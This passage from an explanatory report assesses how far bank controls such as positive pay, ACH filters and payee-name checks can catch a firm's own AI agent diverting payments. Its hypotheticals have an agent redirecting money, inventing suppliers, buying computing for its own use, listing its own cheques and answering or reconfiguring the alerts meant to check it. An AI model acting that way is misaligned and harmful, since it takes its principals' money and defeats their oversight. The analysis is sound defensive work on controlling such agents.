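# Bank-side payment controls as a check on a firm's own AI agents

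## Where does a bank check a firm's payment, and what makes that check independent?

Bank-side payment controls are the checks that banks and payment networks apply to a payment after a firm sends it. Firms sign up for some, such as positive pay, in which the bank pays only items that match a list from the firm. Others apply to nearly every business customer, including limits on payment size, fraud-detection software and, in the UK and the EU, a comparison of the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. Banks designed most of these controls to stop outsiders, such as cheque forgers and fraudsters with stolen passwords.

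Some firms now let an AI agent (agent for short) make their payments. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for the firm. The law also uses the word for a person or company with authority to act for another, an "agent in law". An AI agent that pays suppliers holds the firm's genuine credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, certificates or tokens that the bank uses to recognise the firm's instructions. Diversion happens when the agent uses the firm's money for a purpose the firm did not authorise. Someone may have tricked the agent, or it may have misread its task or be pursuing a goal of its own. The firm's internal records may not reveal much afterwards, because the agent often writes those too, so the bank is the remaining place to check the payment.

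Some enterprises already let AI handle accounts payable (processing and paying supplier bills) from end to end with little human input, according to Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*. Small businesses are warier. They showed more interest in having AI track their bills than in having it pay them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026).

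### From invoice to settlement

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its 400 suppliers a total of about £2m a month, or £5,000 each on average. One supplier, a packaging company, sends an invoice for £40,000.

A payment starts inside the firm, where the agent matches the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record. It looks up the packaging company's account number in the supplier records, gets any approval the firm's rules require, and writes an instruction to the bank. Finance departments have traditionally split these jobs between people, so that whoever adds a supplier cannot also pay it. A single product can now combine them. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes a suite of agents that adds new suppliers, processes their invoices, sends the money and reconciles the transactions, asking a human when a decision falls outside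 preset limits.

The instruction then reaches the sending bank, which is the payer's bank or other payment provider. The bank authenticates the instruction by checking that it came from a recognised user. It looks up the user's entitlements, its record of what that user may do with the account, and confirms that the account holds enough money. Depending on the payment type and the country, it may also compare the payee's name, screen for sanctions and score the payment for fraud risk. The network carries the instruction onward and settles the debt between the two banks. Finally, the receiving bank credits the packaging company. Only the receiving bank knows details of that account such as when it opened and whether money leaves as fast as it arrives. Rapid emptying is a common sign of a mule account, which criminals use to receive or pass on the proceeds of fraud.

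A firm sends its bank very little information about a payment. For payments through Bacs, the UK's batch system for wages and supplier bills, Bacs lists the amount of each payment, the account numbers, the sort codes (which identify bank and branch) and the dates, and advises firms to add a full payment reference. The bank doesn't receive the purchase order or delivery note, so it can know that £40,000 is going to a certain account on Wednesday but has no way of knowing whether the goods arrived.

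Pay.UK, which operates Bacs, explains in *Bacs System Principles* (2026) that an authorised firm, or a bureau working for it, can submit a payment file straight to the central system. The firm's bank sponsors it, issues its digital certificates and handles the exceptions that the system refers back. Several of the bank's checks on such a firm are therefore permissions it granted earlier and don't involve a new look at each payment.

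### How quickly each kind of payment becomes final

A payment is final when the payer can no longer get the money back without help from the payee or the payee's bank. Payment types differ a good deal in this respect.

| Payment type | When the payee has the money | When it is final |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | UK: by the end of the next weekday after the payee deposits it. US: usually within a few days | UK: when the payer's bank agrees to pay, normally on that next weekday. US: generally at midnight on the banking day after the payer's bank receives the cheque |
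| Batch transfer (Bacs in the UK, ACH in the US) | Bacs: third working day. ACH: same day to two business days | In practice, once the payee has the credit. The sender can request a reversal for certain errors, but the account may be empty |
| Wire (US) and CHAPS (UK), for large sums sent one at a time | Same day | At settlement, across accounts at the central bank |
| Instant transfer (Faster Payments in the UK, FedNow and RTP in the US) | Usually seconds | When the receiving bank accepts it |
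| Card | The merchant gets approval in seconds and money within days | The card issuer can reclaim money for months, on grounds that the card network's rules define |

Bacs gives a firm more time to stop a payment than any other UK electronic transfer. A file submitted on Monday moves no money until Wednesday. *Bacs overview*, a guide from the UK bank Griffin, says credits reach Griffin customers' accounts from 7 a.m. that day. Until processing is complete, the bank can remove a payment from the run, which is called "extracting" it. *Bacs System Principles* also provides for reversing a payment that has already been processed. The delay helps only if somebody other than the agent checks the file in the meantime.

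Faster Payments offers no such pause. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) reports that in 5% of cases the receiving bank had accepted a payment without crediting the account at once, for instance because its systems were down for maintenance. Even then, the payment was irrevocable. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026) also lists forward-dated payments, so a firm can schedule a payment for later, but an agent that is free to choose the payment type also controls how long others have to object.

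CHAPS is also extending its hours. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reports that the system now opens for settlement at 06:00 and will open at 01:30 from September 2027, though banks may choose not to send payments in the early hours. If a bank does send a large payment then, it could be final well before the firm's finance team arrives.

### How an AI agent reaches the account

The most common route for an agent's payment appears to be the software that the firm already uses for its books. Accounting Today's *Xero aims to make AI core to platform functionality* quotes Xero, which makes software for small businesses, on an assistant that helps with a bill from data capture through payment and reconciliation. For large companies, SAP's *Autonomous Finance* includes an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. Some software providers collect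 the money from the firm in one sum and pay the suppliers themselves, so the firm's bank sees a transfer to the provider and does not receive the suppliers' names.

An agent can also work inside the bank's own website or app, as a user or on behalf of one. Mercury, a US financial technology company that offers business accounts, launched such a tool in June 2026. It acts with the customer's existing permissions and needs explicit confirmation before each action, according to FF News' *Mercury Launches Command, a New Way to Run Your Business Through Banking* (2026). In the UK, Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) describes a more limited assistant that sets money aside for tax within the firm's own account and flags suspicious invoices.

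A third route is a direct connection, where the agent holds its own key and sends instructions straight to the provider's systems. Meow, a San Francisco company, offers this for ACH transfers and wires. Meow's *What Is an MCP Server for Business Banking* (2026) describes three levels of permission. An agent can be allowed only to read balances and transactions, to prepare payments for the account holder to approve, or to send payments itself within spending limits. Crawford (2026) wrote in the launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, that by default agents cannot move money unilaterally and the customer stays in the loop for any movement of funds. That default may well hold, but customers can choose the third level, where the agent sends payments without their approving each one. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform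 for AI agents* (2026) also notes that a business with many payments can configure higher thresholds and fewer approval steps.

Open banking lets a regulated outside company start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, and UK law requires banks to allow this. The customer can also agree to a variable recurring payment, which is a standing permission for payments of differing amounts. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Open banking* reports that these make up 16% of open banking transactions in the UK. An AI agent can use such a company's tools. For example, TrueLayer, an open banking provider, lists functions that an AI assistant can call, including one that makes a payout to an outside bank account. It recommends trying them in a test environment because assistants do not always behave predictably. The payout comes from an account the firm holds with TrueLayer,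 so the firm's main bank is not involved.

Finally, some agents pay by card. PYMNTS's *Visa and Ramp Develop AI Agents for Corporate Bill Pay* reports that Visa and Ramp, a spending-management company, plan to automate corporate bills. Visa has also run live trials. In July 2026, an agent from the Chinese payments company LianLian worked out what the buyer needed, suggested and compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, all within set spending and approval parameters (Grant, 2026, *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial*). In the October pilot, agents from BILL, a bill-payment company, only paid invoices that the buyer had already approved, through the suppliers' own websites (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The difference matters for diversion because LianLian's agent also helped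 decide what to buy.

Agents may eventually have their own accounts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International, a Singapore-based payments group, has introduced a business account that an agent can hold, with identity checks and real-time monitoring. Ant promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. This promise doesn't clearly cover losses when an agent diverts money on its own initiative.

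### A recognised user and an unwanted payment

With all these routes, the provider receives an instruction with credentials it recognises. The credentials authenticate the sender but don't show whether the firm wanted the payment. In Bacs, for example, digital certificates support non-repudiation, meaning that a firm cannot plausibly deny that its certificate signed a file. If the agent holds the certificate, a diverted payment and a legitimate one have equally good proof of origin.

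The law firm Ashfords works through the consequences in Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or pay one that matches its purchase order although the firm disputes the goods. Either payment could pass authentication. What remains is whether the agent stayed within the substance of its authority, and Ashfords argues that consent has to become a set of limits that a system can apply, such as maximum amounts, approved payees and an expiry date. This is sensible, although it moves the difficulty: a £40,000 payment to an approved payee can respect every such limit and still be one the firm would have refused. (Whether the law would call it "authorised" is a further matter, and depends on the country's payment rules.)

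Better identification of agents would be of limited help. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, discusses a move from "know your customer" checks to "know your agent" ones. A bank that knew an agent had sent an instruction could apply different limits or monitor the agent more closely, but a correctly identified agent can still send the wrong payment. Munday also notes that payment systems produce the same result from the same input, while an agent may phrase a request differently each time or retry in unexpected ways, so the systems need a way to detect erroneous instructions from agents.

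The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, notes that the current regulations predate this kind of AI and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

### Four ways to lose £40,000

What a bank could notice depends on how the money is diverted. Suppose the agent that handles the packaging invoice diverts £40,000 in one of four ways. That is eight times the firm's average monthly payment to a supplier but only 2% of what it pays all suppliers in a month. A firm with 400 suppliers probably has a few whose bills are that large.

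- A *redirected payment* goes to a different account from the real supplier's. The invoice is genuine and the packaging company is still owed its money, so sooner or later it will complain, quite possibly to an inbox that the agent manages.
- With an *invented supplier*, the agent pays a company that has never supplied anything and does not exist as a business. The receiving account bears the matching name. Nobody is waiting for the money, and nobody will chase it.
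- An *unwanted purchase* involves a genuine vendor, which delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The firm did not want it. The agent might, for example, have bought computing for its own use. A card dispute offers little hope here, since the goods arrived as described.
- The *listed cheque* is one that the agent raised itself and then put on the issue file, the list of cheques that the firm sends its bank for positive pay.

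### Three tests of independence

A control can run on the bank's computers and still depend on the firm's agent. Even if the bank operates the control faithfully, everything that matters about it can come from the firm, and therefore from the agent if the agent does the firm's banking. To judge a control's independence, it helps to ask whether its information, its settings and the decisions on its alerts pass through the agent.

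The information test concerns what the bank compares the payment with. If a bank checks an account number against a supplier list that the agent uploaded, it is comparing two things the agent provided. The receiving bank keeps its own record of who owns the account, which the agent cannot edit.

The settings test concerns who can change the control. According to FF News, Mercury's tool can send payments and also update card limits and user permissions. Every change needs the customer's confirmation, and the tool cannot exceed that customer's own rights. But if a firm gave its agent an administrator's login, the agent would control both the payments and the limits. Meow's arrangement does better on this test, provided the agent has no access to the dashboard, where the account holder sets the permission level of the agent's key and can revoke the key at once.

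The decision test concerns who answers when the bank stops a payment or asks about it. If the bank's query arrives in a mailbox or queue that the agent works through, the agent answers it. Approvals can raise a similar problem even when a human decides. Crawford writes that customers can approve a payment wherever they already work, including in the AI assistant Claude, text messages and Telegram, and that a secure link handles sensitive actions outside the chat. The value of the human's decision depends on what they see. A page that shows the payee and amount from the provider's own record lets them catch a wrong payment, whereas a summary from the agent mostly gives them the agent's own account of it. A control that relies on the agent's summary passes the decision test but fails the information test.

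A control can also pass all three and still miss the diversion. In the unwanted purchase, the vendor is real, the account belongs to the vendor and the name matches. The receiving bank could answer every question about that account truthfully, with no input from the agent, and its answers would not show that the firm had no use for the computing.

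## What does positive pay stop, and what if the agent supplies the list?

Positive pay protects a firm against cheques that it never wrote or that somebody changed after it wrote them. Many American banks offer the service, so suppose the firm with 400 suppliers has a US arm that pays some of them by cheque from a dollar account, and that the AI agent runs those payments too.

### How the bank matches a cheque to the list

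The firm first sends the bank an issue file, which lists its cheques. In Fidelity Bank's *Positive Pay User Guide*, each entry has a serial number, an amount, a status and an issue date, and can include the payee's name. The serial number reveals a cheque the firm never issued, or one presented twice. The amount reveals an alteration. The status (issued, voided or stopped) reveals a cheque the firm cancelled, and the date reveals one that arrives too early or too late. Most accounting systems can export a suitable file, so nobody has to type the entries.

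The supplier deposits the cheque, and the supplier's bank passes it to the firm's bank for payment, a step called presentment. Software at the firm's bank then looks for the matching entry. If the details agree, the bank pays without alerting anyone. If they don't, the bank holds the cheque as an exception and asks the firm's designated users whether to pay or return it.

Banc of California's *User Guide* gives a firm from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time to decide on exceptions. If nobody has decided by the cut-off, the bank applies a default, which is either "pay" or "return". A default of "return" protects the money but can bounce a genuine cheque because of a typing error in the file, and the firm then has to issue a new one. A default of "pay" avoids this, but First National Bank in Sioux Falls' *Positive Pay Enhancement FAQ* warns that the firm accepts liability for any fraudulent cheque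 that the default lets through. The law firm Fredrikson mentions a compromise in which the bank pays small exceptions automatically and returns large ones.

Standard positive pay does not check the payee's name. Payee positive pay reads the name on the cheque, scores its similarity to the name on file and raises an exception if the score is too low. Fidelity Bank cautions that the scoring can reject good cheques when a firm formats them badly, and First National Bank in Sioux Falls notes that the software may read part of the address as the name until it learns the firm's cheque design.

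In reverse positive pay, the bank shows the firm each day's cheques and the firm picks out the ones to return, so no issue file is needed. Fidelity Bank allows only "pay" as the default for this version. That is also the only default in the *Positive Pay Customer User Guide* that Alkami, a banking software company, wrote for customers of banks such as Mascoma Bank. The two guides share much of their wording and probably describe the same software. If nobody logs in that day, the bank pays every cheque, although the firm can ask for an alert about cheques above a set amount.

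### Four cheques arrive

Suppose the issue file contains three cheques. The agent wrote two of them for genuine bills. The third, for $40,000, has no corresponding bill. A forger has also printed a counterfeit cheque.

| Entry on the issue file | What arrives at the bank | Standard positive pay | Payee positive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2101, $1,850, Dale Freight | No. 2101, $18,500, Dale Freight | Exception (amount) | Exception (amount) |
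| No. 2102, $6,200, Orchard Print | No. 2102, $6,200, J. Cole | Bank pays | Exception (payee) |
| No entry | No. 2960, $9,900, J. Cole | Exception (no such cheque) | Exception (no such cheque) |
| No. 2103, $40,000, Northgate Supplies | No. 2103, $40,000, Northgate Supplies | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Marks (2026), in *Check fraud is rising. Here’s how businesses can protect themselves*, describes a thief who stole a client's cheque from the post, changed the payee and amount, and cashed it. Counterfeiters copied another client's cheque. Positive pay would very probably have stopped the altered cheque, since even the standard version compares the amount.

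The listed cheque raises no exception because the agent wrote both the cheque and the list entry that the bank compares it with. Better matching software wouldn't help, because even a perfect reading of the payee's name would confirm only that the agent had used the same name twice. The firm doesn't get a chance to object either, because the bank asks for a decision only when the cheque and the list differ. The redirected payment and the unwanted purchase would also match if the agent made them by cheque.

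Positive pay can be a strong check on an agent that prints cheques, provided the agent has no part in writing the issue file. If an employee built the file from bills that people had approved, any cheque the agent raised on its own would have no matching entry, and the bank would treat it like a counterfeit.

### Who keeps the list and who answers the alerts?

If one agent prints the cheques, uploads the file and handles the exceptions, positive pay fails the information and decision tests of independence. If the agent's login also has administrator rights, positive pay fails the settings test too. Banks offer ways to split these tasks, but a firm often has to ask for them.

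Alkami's software has separate privileges for loading and approving an issue file. With dual approval switched on, a file stays suspended until another user approves it. At Fidelity Bank, a firm with no other user available can ask the bank to approve the file, but the bank has never seen the invoices and would have little way of telling that Northgate Supplies was owed nothing. An employee who looks only at the file has much the same problem. To catch the $40,000 cheque, they would need the bill and some evidence that the goods had arrived, from a source that the agent doesn't write to. Checking every entry that thoroughly would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but checking new payees and the largest cheques is realistic.

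The firm also has to control changes after approval. Alkami describes a privilege for editing listed cheques, and users can add entries even after a cheque has reached the bank. Where the bank lets customers manage their own users, an administrator can create new users and choose their privileges. An agent with administrator rights could therefore create the second approver itself, so a firm that relies on dual approval should give those rights only to people.

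The bank emails or texts alerts about exceptions to users the firm has named, and the firm can require a second user to confirm each decision. U.S. Bank's *Positive Pay Exception List*, a demonstration page, shows the user and the time beside each decision, which is useful evidence later. But it identifies a login, so if the agent works through an employee's login, the record will show the employee. The same page has a link for changing the default decision. At Banc of California, users can also correct the details of an exception, which clears it, so whoever answers the alert may be able to change the data that caused it.

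Reverse positive pay may work better than ordinary positive pay against a cheque the agent has listed, although it looks like the weaker product. The bank shows the firm the cheques presented that day, so a person who reviews them sees the $40,000 payment to Northgate Supplies even though no record contradicts it. That person has to log in every day, because the bank pays by default, and has to notice an unfamiliar supplier among the rest. A firm on the ordinary service can get some of the same benefit from an Alkami feature that lets it visually inspect the payees on cheques that raised no exception.

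### Debits that other companies pull from the account

Banks apply the same idea to ACH, the US batch payment system, but only to debits. In an ACH debit, the company collecting the money starts the payment through its own bank, as a utility does when it collects a monthly bill. The paying firm's bank first learns of the debit when the request arrives, so it needs a way to know whether the firm agreed. Three controls are common. With an ACH block, the bank rejects all debits. With an ACH filter, it accepts debits only from approved originators, the companies that the firm allows to collect from it. With ACH positive pay, it holds a debit from any other company and asks the firm whether to pay it.

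None of these controls applies to an ACH credit, where the firm sends the money itself. The bank is acting on the firm's own instruction, so it has no outsider's claim to check. If the agent sends the redirected payment or the payment to the invented supplier by ACH credit or wire, even a total block on debits won't stop it.

Positive pay has a better chance of catching the unwanted purchase. Suppose the computing company collects its monthly fee by ACH debit. Its first collection comes from an originator that isn't on the list, so the bank raises an exception, and a person who sees it can ask what the firm is buying. If the user decides to pay, Banc of California automatically adds the originator to the firm's approved list, with no maximum amount and for all types of debit, unless the user changes those settings. Later collections then raise no exception, so if the agent approves the first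 one, the firm may get no further alerts about the purchase.

### How common is cheque fraud, and who uses positive pay?

Fraudsters still target cheques more often than any other payment method at US firms. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights* (2026), 58% of organisations reported actual or attempted cheque fraud in 2025, compared with 30% for ACH debits and 25% for wires. The association surveyed 465 treasury staff, more than half of them at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1bn, so the figures may not describe small firms well. About 87% of organisations still use cheques, often because suppliers insist on them.

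The trend is less clear. In the previous year's survey, cheque fraud affected 63% of firms, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Check fraud remains top threat*, so the share has since fallen. But the more than 400 risk professionals at financial institutions surveyed for Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) reported more fraud attempts and losses, with cheques and debit cards hit hardest. Both could be right, since fewer firms might each be facing more attempts.

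Most of this fraud comes from outside the firm, which helps to explain why positive pay trusts the firm's own list. The Association for Financial Professionals found that, among organisations that had experienced payments fraud, 51% blamed outsiders using methods such as forged cheques and stolen cards, and only 3% named an insider. The insider figure is probably too low, because firms can count only the insiders they detect.

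Many firms don't use positive pay. In Nacha's *Time to ‘Stop Apologizing for Fraud Protection’* (2026), Tim Kindschuh of Q2, which sells the service to banks, says that many institutions offer it only after a fraud or when a customer asks. Advisers to Nacha, which sets the ACH network's rules, have discussed enrolling customers automatically and letting them opt out. Fredrikson puts the usual price at $25 to $75 a month, which is small compared with a $40,000 cheque, and says that some banks still don't offer the service.

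### Who bears the loss on a bad cheque?

US cheque law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states adopt with local changes. Nebraska's version is close to the model, while New York has kept an older wording of the negligence rule, *Negligence Contributing to Alteration or Unauthorized Signature* (New York State Senate). Wires and other electronic transfers come under different rules.

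Under *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-401*, a bank may charge an account only for items that are "properly payable", which requires the customer's authorisation. So if a stranger forges a firm's cheque and the bank pays it, the bank normally bears the loss.

The listed cheque is different, since nobody forged it. One of the code's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the law, covers a very similar case. A company's treasurer, who is authorised to sign cheques, writes one to himself although the company owes him nothing. The company is still bound, because he had authority to sign. If a court treated an AI agent with signing authority the same way, the firm would bear the loss on the $40,000 cheque. The issue file would make matters worse for the firm, because Fredrikson recommends that positive pay agreements limit the bank's liability for following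 the customer's instructions, and the file is one of those instructions.

Different rules apply when someone cashes a genuine cheque by forging the payee's endorsement, the signature that transfers the cheque. *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-405* puts this loss on the employer if it entrusted the dishonest employee with "responsibility" for cheques, which includes preparing them and supplying payees' names or addresses. In one official example, a clerk changes a supplier's address in the computer that prints the cheques, collects the cheque and deposits it in an account under the supplier's name. The employer bears the loss even if it was careful. The stated reason is that an employer can prevent such fraud better than a bank can, by choosing and supervising its staff.

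The invented supplier falls under section 3-404, and the result is similar. The D.C. Council's comment on that section gives the example of an outsider who breaks into the computer that controls a company's cheque-writing machine and makes out a cheque to a company that doesn't exist. The bank would normally bear the loss on such a forgery, but in the example the company bears it because it had agreed that the bank could charge its account for any cheque from the machine, authorised or not.

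Carelessness can shift these losses. Under *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*, a firm cannot complain of a forgery or alteration if its own carelessness contributed substantially to it. The D.C. Council's comment gives the example of an employer who keeps a signature stamp and blank cheques in an unlocked drawer. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. A receiving bank might have to contribute if it let a stranger open an account in a well-known company's name without evidence and then wire a large sum abroad. According to the D.C. Council's comment on section 4-406, a bank is not careless merely because it pays cheques automatically without looking at each one, provided its procedure is reasonable and comparable banks commonly follow it.

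*Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-406* also requires a customer to examine its bank statements with reasonable promptness and report any unauthorised signature or alteration. After a reasonable period of up to 30 days, a customer that should have spotted the problem generally cannot recover for further cheques by the same wrongdoer that the bank pays before hearing of it. After a year, the customer loses the right to complain of the signature or alteration at all. A firm whose agent also reconciles the statements takes a considerable risk, because these deadlines run whether or not a person looks. The firm has some protection if a payee was changed, since a statement that lists only numbers, amounts and dates wouldn't reveal the change.

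### When the firm has declined positive pay

Much depends on the account agreement, because banks and customers can change many of these rules by contract. The only limits in *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-103* are that a bank cannot disclaim responsibility for its own bad faith or lack of ordinary care, or limit the damages for either.

In late 2005, thieves stole a cheque for $153,856.46 from Schultz Foods, a snack company. They changed the payee's name to that of an unwitting accomplice, who deposited the cheque and wired the money to Singapore. The company's account had seen unauthorised activity three times before. Its bank, Wachovia, had twice suggested that it either close the account or adopt positive pay, and each time it had closed the account instead. The company believed that positive pay would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but adapting its computers would have cost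 less than $500.

Schultz Foods' insurer paid the claim and sued the bank. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled for the bank in *Cincinnati Insurance Company v. Wachovia Bank, National Association* (2010). Without an agreement to the contrary, Wachovia would have been liable, because nobody at Schultz Foods had authorised the altered cheque. But the account agreement barred claims over any fraud that a service the bank offered "was designed to detect or deter" if the customer had turned that service down. The court found the term reasonable because positive pay was cheap and practical. It noted that the term could not have protected a careless bank, but the insurer had not alleged that Wachovia was careless in paying this cheque.

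An Ohio federal court has also made a business customer bear the risk of unauthorised cheques because of the wording of its account agreement, according to *Ohio Court Enforces "State Of The Art" Language Regarding Positive-Pay* (Mealey's). Such terms may be becoming more common. Kindschuh reports seeing more contracts that put fraud losses on businesses that decline positive pay.

Under the Wachovia wording alone, a firm that turned down positive pay would not lose its claim over a cheque that its AI agent had put on the firm's list, because positive pay isn't designed to detect listed cheques. The firm would probably lose anyway, on the ground that its agent had authority to issue cheques. Buying positive pay therefore protects the firm's position against forgers but does little to protect it against its own agent.

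### Is an AI agent an "employee"?

Section 3-405 defines "employee" to include independent contractors and their employees, but does not mention software. A court could easily conclude that an AI agent, which cannot make an employment contract, falls outside the definition.

The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. The firm chose the agent, set its permissions and could have supervised it, while the bank could do none of this. The definition of "responsibility" is also based on tasks, and supplying payees' names and addresses is a large part of what a payment agent does. Still, the rule applies only if the employee, or someone acting in concert with the employee, makes the fraudulent endorsement. It might cover an agent that colluded with a person to cash a cheque, but it fits badly if an outsider tricked the agent, because the agent wasn't acting in concert with the outsider.

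Intent raises a similar difficulty under the code. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.3A-110. Identification of person to whom instrument is payable*, when a machine signs a cheque, the payee depends on the intent of "the person who supplied the name". If the agent chose the name, it is unclear whose intent counts. This could matter when the agent makes out a cheque to a real supplier without intending the supplier to receive it. It hardly matters for the invented supplier, since section 3-404 covers fictitious payees regardless of intent.

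Courts may avoid the puzzle by attributing the agent's acts to the firm. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor and will instead ask whether the company that deployed it authorised its conduct. A firm could reply that it authorised the agent to pay only genuine bills, but the treasurer's company could have said the same about its treasurer.

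If section 3-405 does not cover AI agents, a bank facing a forged endorsement could still rely on section 3-406, but it would have to prove that the firm was careless and that the carelessness contributed substantially to the forgery. A firm that let one agent print cheques, keep the issue file and answer the exceptions would look a lot like the employer with the unlocked drawer. A firm that had split those jobs and checked new payees would have a good defence, which section 3-405 would deny it. The meaning of "employee" therefore matters most to careful firms. Banks can ask customers to accept every cheque that an AI agent issues, as the company in the official example did with its machine, without waiting for a court to settle that meaning.

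## Does checking the payee's name reveal a diverted payment?

When UK and EU banks check a new payee's name, they compare the name the agent enters with the receiving bank's own records. Using those records gives the check an advantage over positive pay. The check can reveal that an account doesn't belong to the company the agent named, but not whether the firm owes that company anything.

### How Confirmation of Payee works

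The UK service, Confirmation of Payee, starts when a payer sets up a new payee. According to Pay.UK's *Common Confirmation of Payee questions answered*, the payer enters the payee's name, sort code and account number, and sometimes the type of account or an extra reference such as a building society roll number. The sending bank passes these details to the receiving bank, which compares them with its record of the account. The payer then sees one of four results before deciding whether to pay.

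| Result | Meaning | What the payer learns | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | That the details agree | Go ahead |
| Close match | The name is similar | The account holder's actual name | Correct the name and try again, or contact the payee |
| No match | The name is wrong | That the details do not agree | Contact the payee before paying |
| Unavailable | No comparison took place, for instance because the request timed out, the account does not exist or its holder opted out | That the name is unchecked | Confirm the details with the payee some other way |

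Even a "no match" result does not stop the payment. HSBC tells customers that a payer who gets this result should check with the payee but can go ahead without checking. Virgin Money warns that it might not get the money back if the payer continues after a close match or no match. UK Finance advises payers to be wary of anyone who tells them to ignore a "no match", since a fraudster can prepare a victim for the warning.

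Business names cause some false alarms. A business account matches on its registered name or on a trading name registered to the account. If the packaging company invoices as Brightwell Boxes but its bank account lists only JTW Holdings Ltd, the firm would get "no match" on a legitimate payment. A firm with 400 suppliers probably has several such suppliers, and anyone who deals with enough harmless warnings may start to ignore them.

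### What the check makes of the £40,000

Confirmation of Payee is best suited to catching redirected payments. Suppose a fraudster emails the agent to say that the packaging company has changed banks, and the agent believes it. The agent enters the packaging company's name with the fraudster's account number. The receiving bank finds a different name on the account, so the result is "no match". The check works because the agent is trying to pay the right company and has no reason to enter any other name.

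An agent that redirects the money on its own initiative is harder to catch. If it enters the account holder's real name, the check returns a match. The only discrepancy is then between the bank's list of payees and the firm's supplier records, and someone other than the agent would have to compare the two to find it.

The invented supplier also produces a match, because the receiving account is in the supplier's name. The main obstacle to this diversion is the receiving bank's earlier decision on whether to open an account in that name. If the bank opens one for a business that doesn't exist, Confirmation of Payee will return a match to every payer who checks the account against that name.

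If the agent paid for the unwanted purchase by bank transfer, the payee's name would match too. Confirmation of Payee wouldn't apply to a card payment.

The check therefore protects a firm much better against a fraudster who deceives its agent than against an agent that diverts payments itself. It is still useful, because impostors already trick human staff by sending new bank details, and there is little reason to expect they won't try this with agents.

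### Which payments get a check?

The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the UK's payment networks, reports that more than 320 organisations offer Confirmation of Payee, covering over 99% of Faster Payments and completing over 2 million checks a day. Pay.UK explains that the service covers new payees and changes to existing ones, and that banks may not check later payments to the same payee, so the 99% is not the share of payments checked. If an agent sets up a fraudster's account as a payee and then sends it £5,000 a month, the firm may get only one warning, before the first payment.

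Coverage also depends on the type of payment. Pay.UK's rules allow banks to offer the check for CHAPS, Faster Payments and Bacs, but Wise, a payments company, tells its customers that the check doesn't cover Bacs. If a firm submits its Bacs file straight to the central system, its bank has no obvious chance to show a warning, so the firm needs to check each supplier's name when adding it to its records, well before the payment run.

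Batch payments have a separate exemption. Some smaller payment providers reach the networks through a larger bank and send it a file of payments at the end of the day, when the customer is not present. The Payment Systems Regulator treats these files as bulk payments and does not require a name check for them, though a provider can still choose to check the names earlier.

On a direct connection, the firm's software receives the result of the name check as data rather than on a screen, and the firm has to decide what the software does with it. If a software provider pays the suppliers on the firm's behalf, any check on their names is up to that provider.

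The regulator ordered the biggest retail banks to introduce the check by March 2020 and a further 32 providers to follow by October 2023 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2025). Most of the rest had until the end of October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) proposes to remove the expiry date from the order behind the later deadlines and extend the order to more firms. The regulator's reason is that the check works only if both banks take part. The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK PSR consults on extending and expanding CoP specific direction 17* (2026) notes that firms under the order must be able to both send and answer checks.

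### Verification of Payee in the EU

Banks in the euro area have had to offer an equivalent service, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives banks in EU countries outside the euro area until 9 July 2027. The sending bank must run the check, free of charge, immediately after the payer enters the payee's details and before the payer can authorise the payment. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the payer the account holder's name. If it doesn't match, the bank must warn that the money might go to an account the named payee does not hold. The payer can still authorise the payment, and the regulation forbids banks to run the check in a way that stops them from doing so.

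The bank must offer the check whatever channel the payer uses, so the duty covers an agent's direct connection as well as a website. If an open banking company supplies the payee's name or account number for the payer, that company must ensure the information is correct.

The regulation also partly solves the problem of trading names. A bank can let payers identify a company by a tax number or another unique code instead of its name. If the receiving bank has such a code on record for the account holder, it compares the two. This would clear up the confusion over Brightwell Boxes, but it wouldn't catch an agent that chose the wrong company and entered that company's code correctly.

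Business payers can opt out of the check when they submit several payments as a package, and can opt back in at any time. A firm that pays 400 suppliers in one monthly file has a reason to opt out, since a few unfamiliar trading names could otherwise delay the whole run. The bank must warn the firm about the risk when the firm opts out, but the regulation doesn't specify which of the firm's users may make that choice. If the agent's login can switch the check off, the control fails the settings test of independence, so a firm should ask its bank to accept that instruction only from a named person. It should also check each new supplier individually before first including it in a file.

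The check also affects who pays for a mistake. A bank that has met all its duties under the regulation is not liable for sending money to the wrong account if the payer gave it the wrong account number. A bank that failed to run the check properly must refund the payer without delay if the failure led to a defective payment. If the receiving bank caused the failure, it must compensate the sending bank. These rules do not entitle a firm to a refund if its agent received a correct warning and paid anyway.

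### When the agent receives the warning

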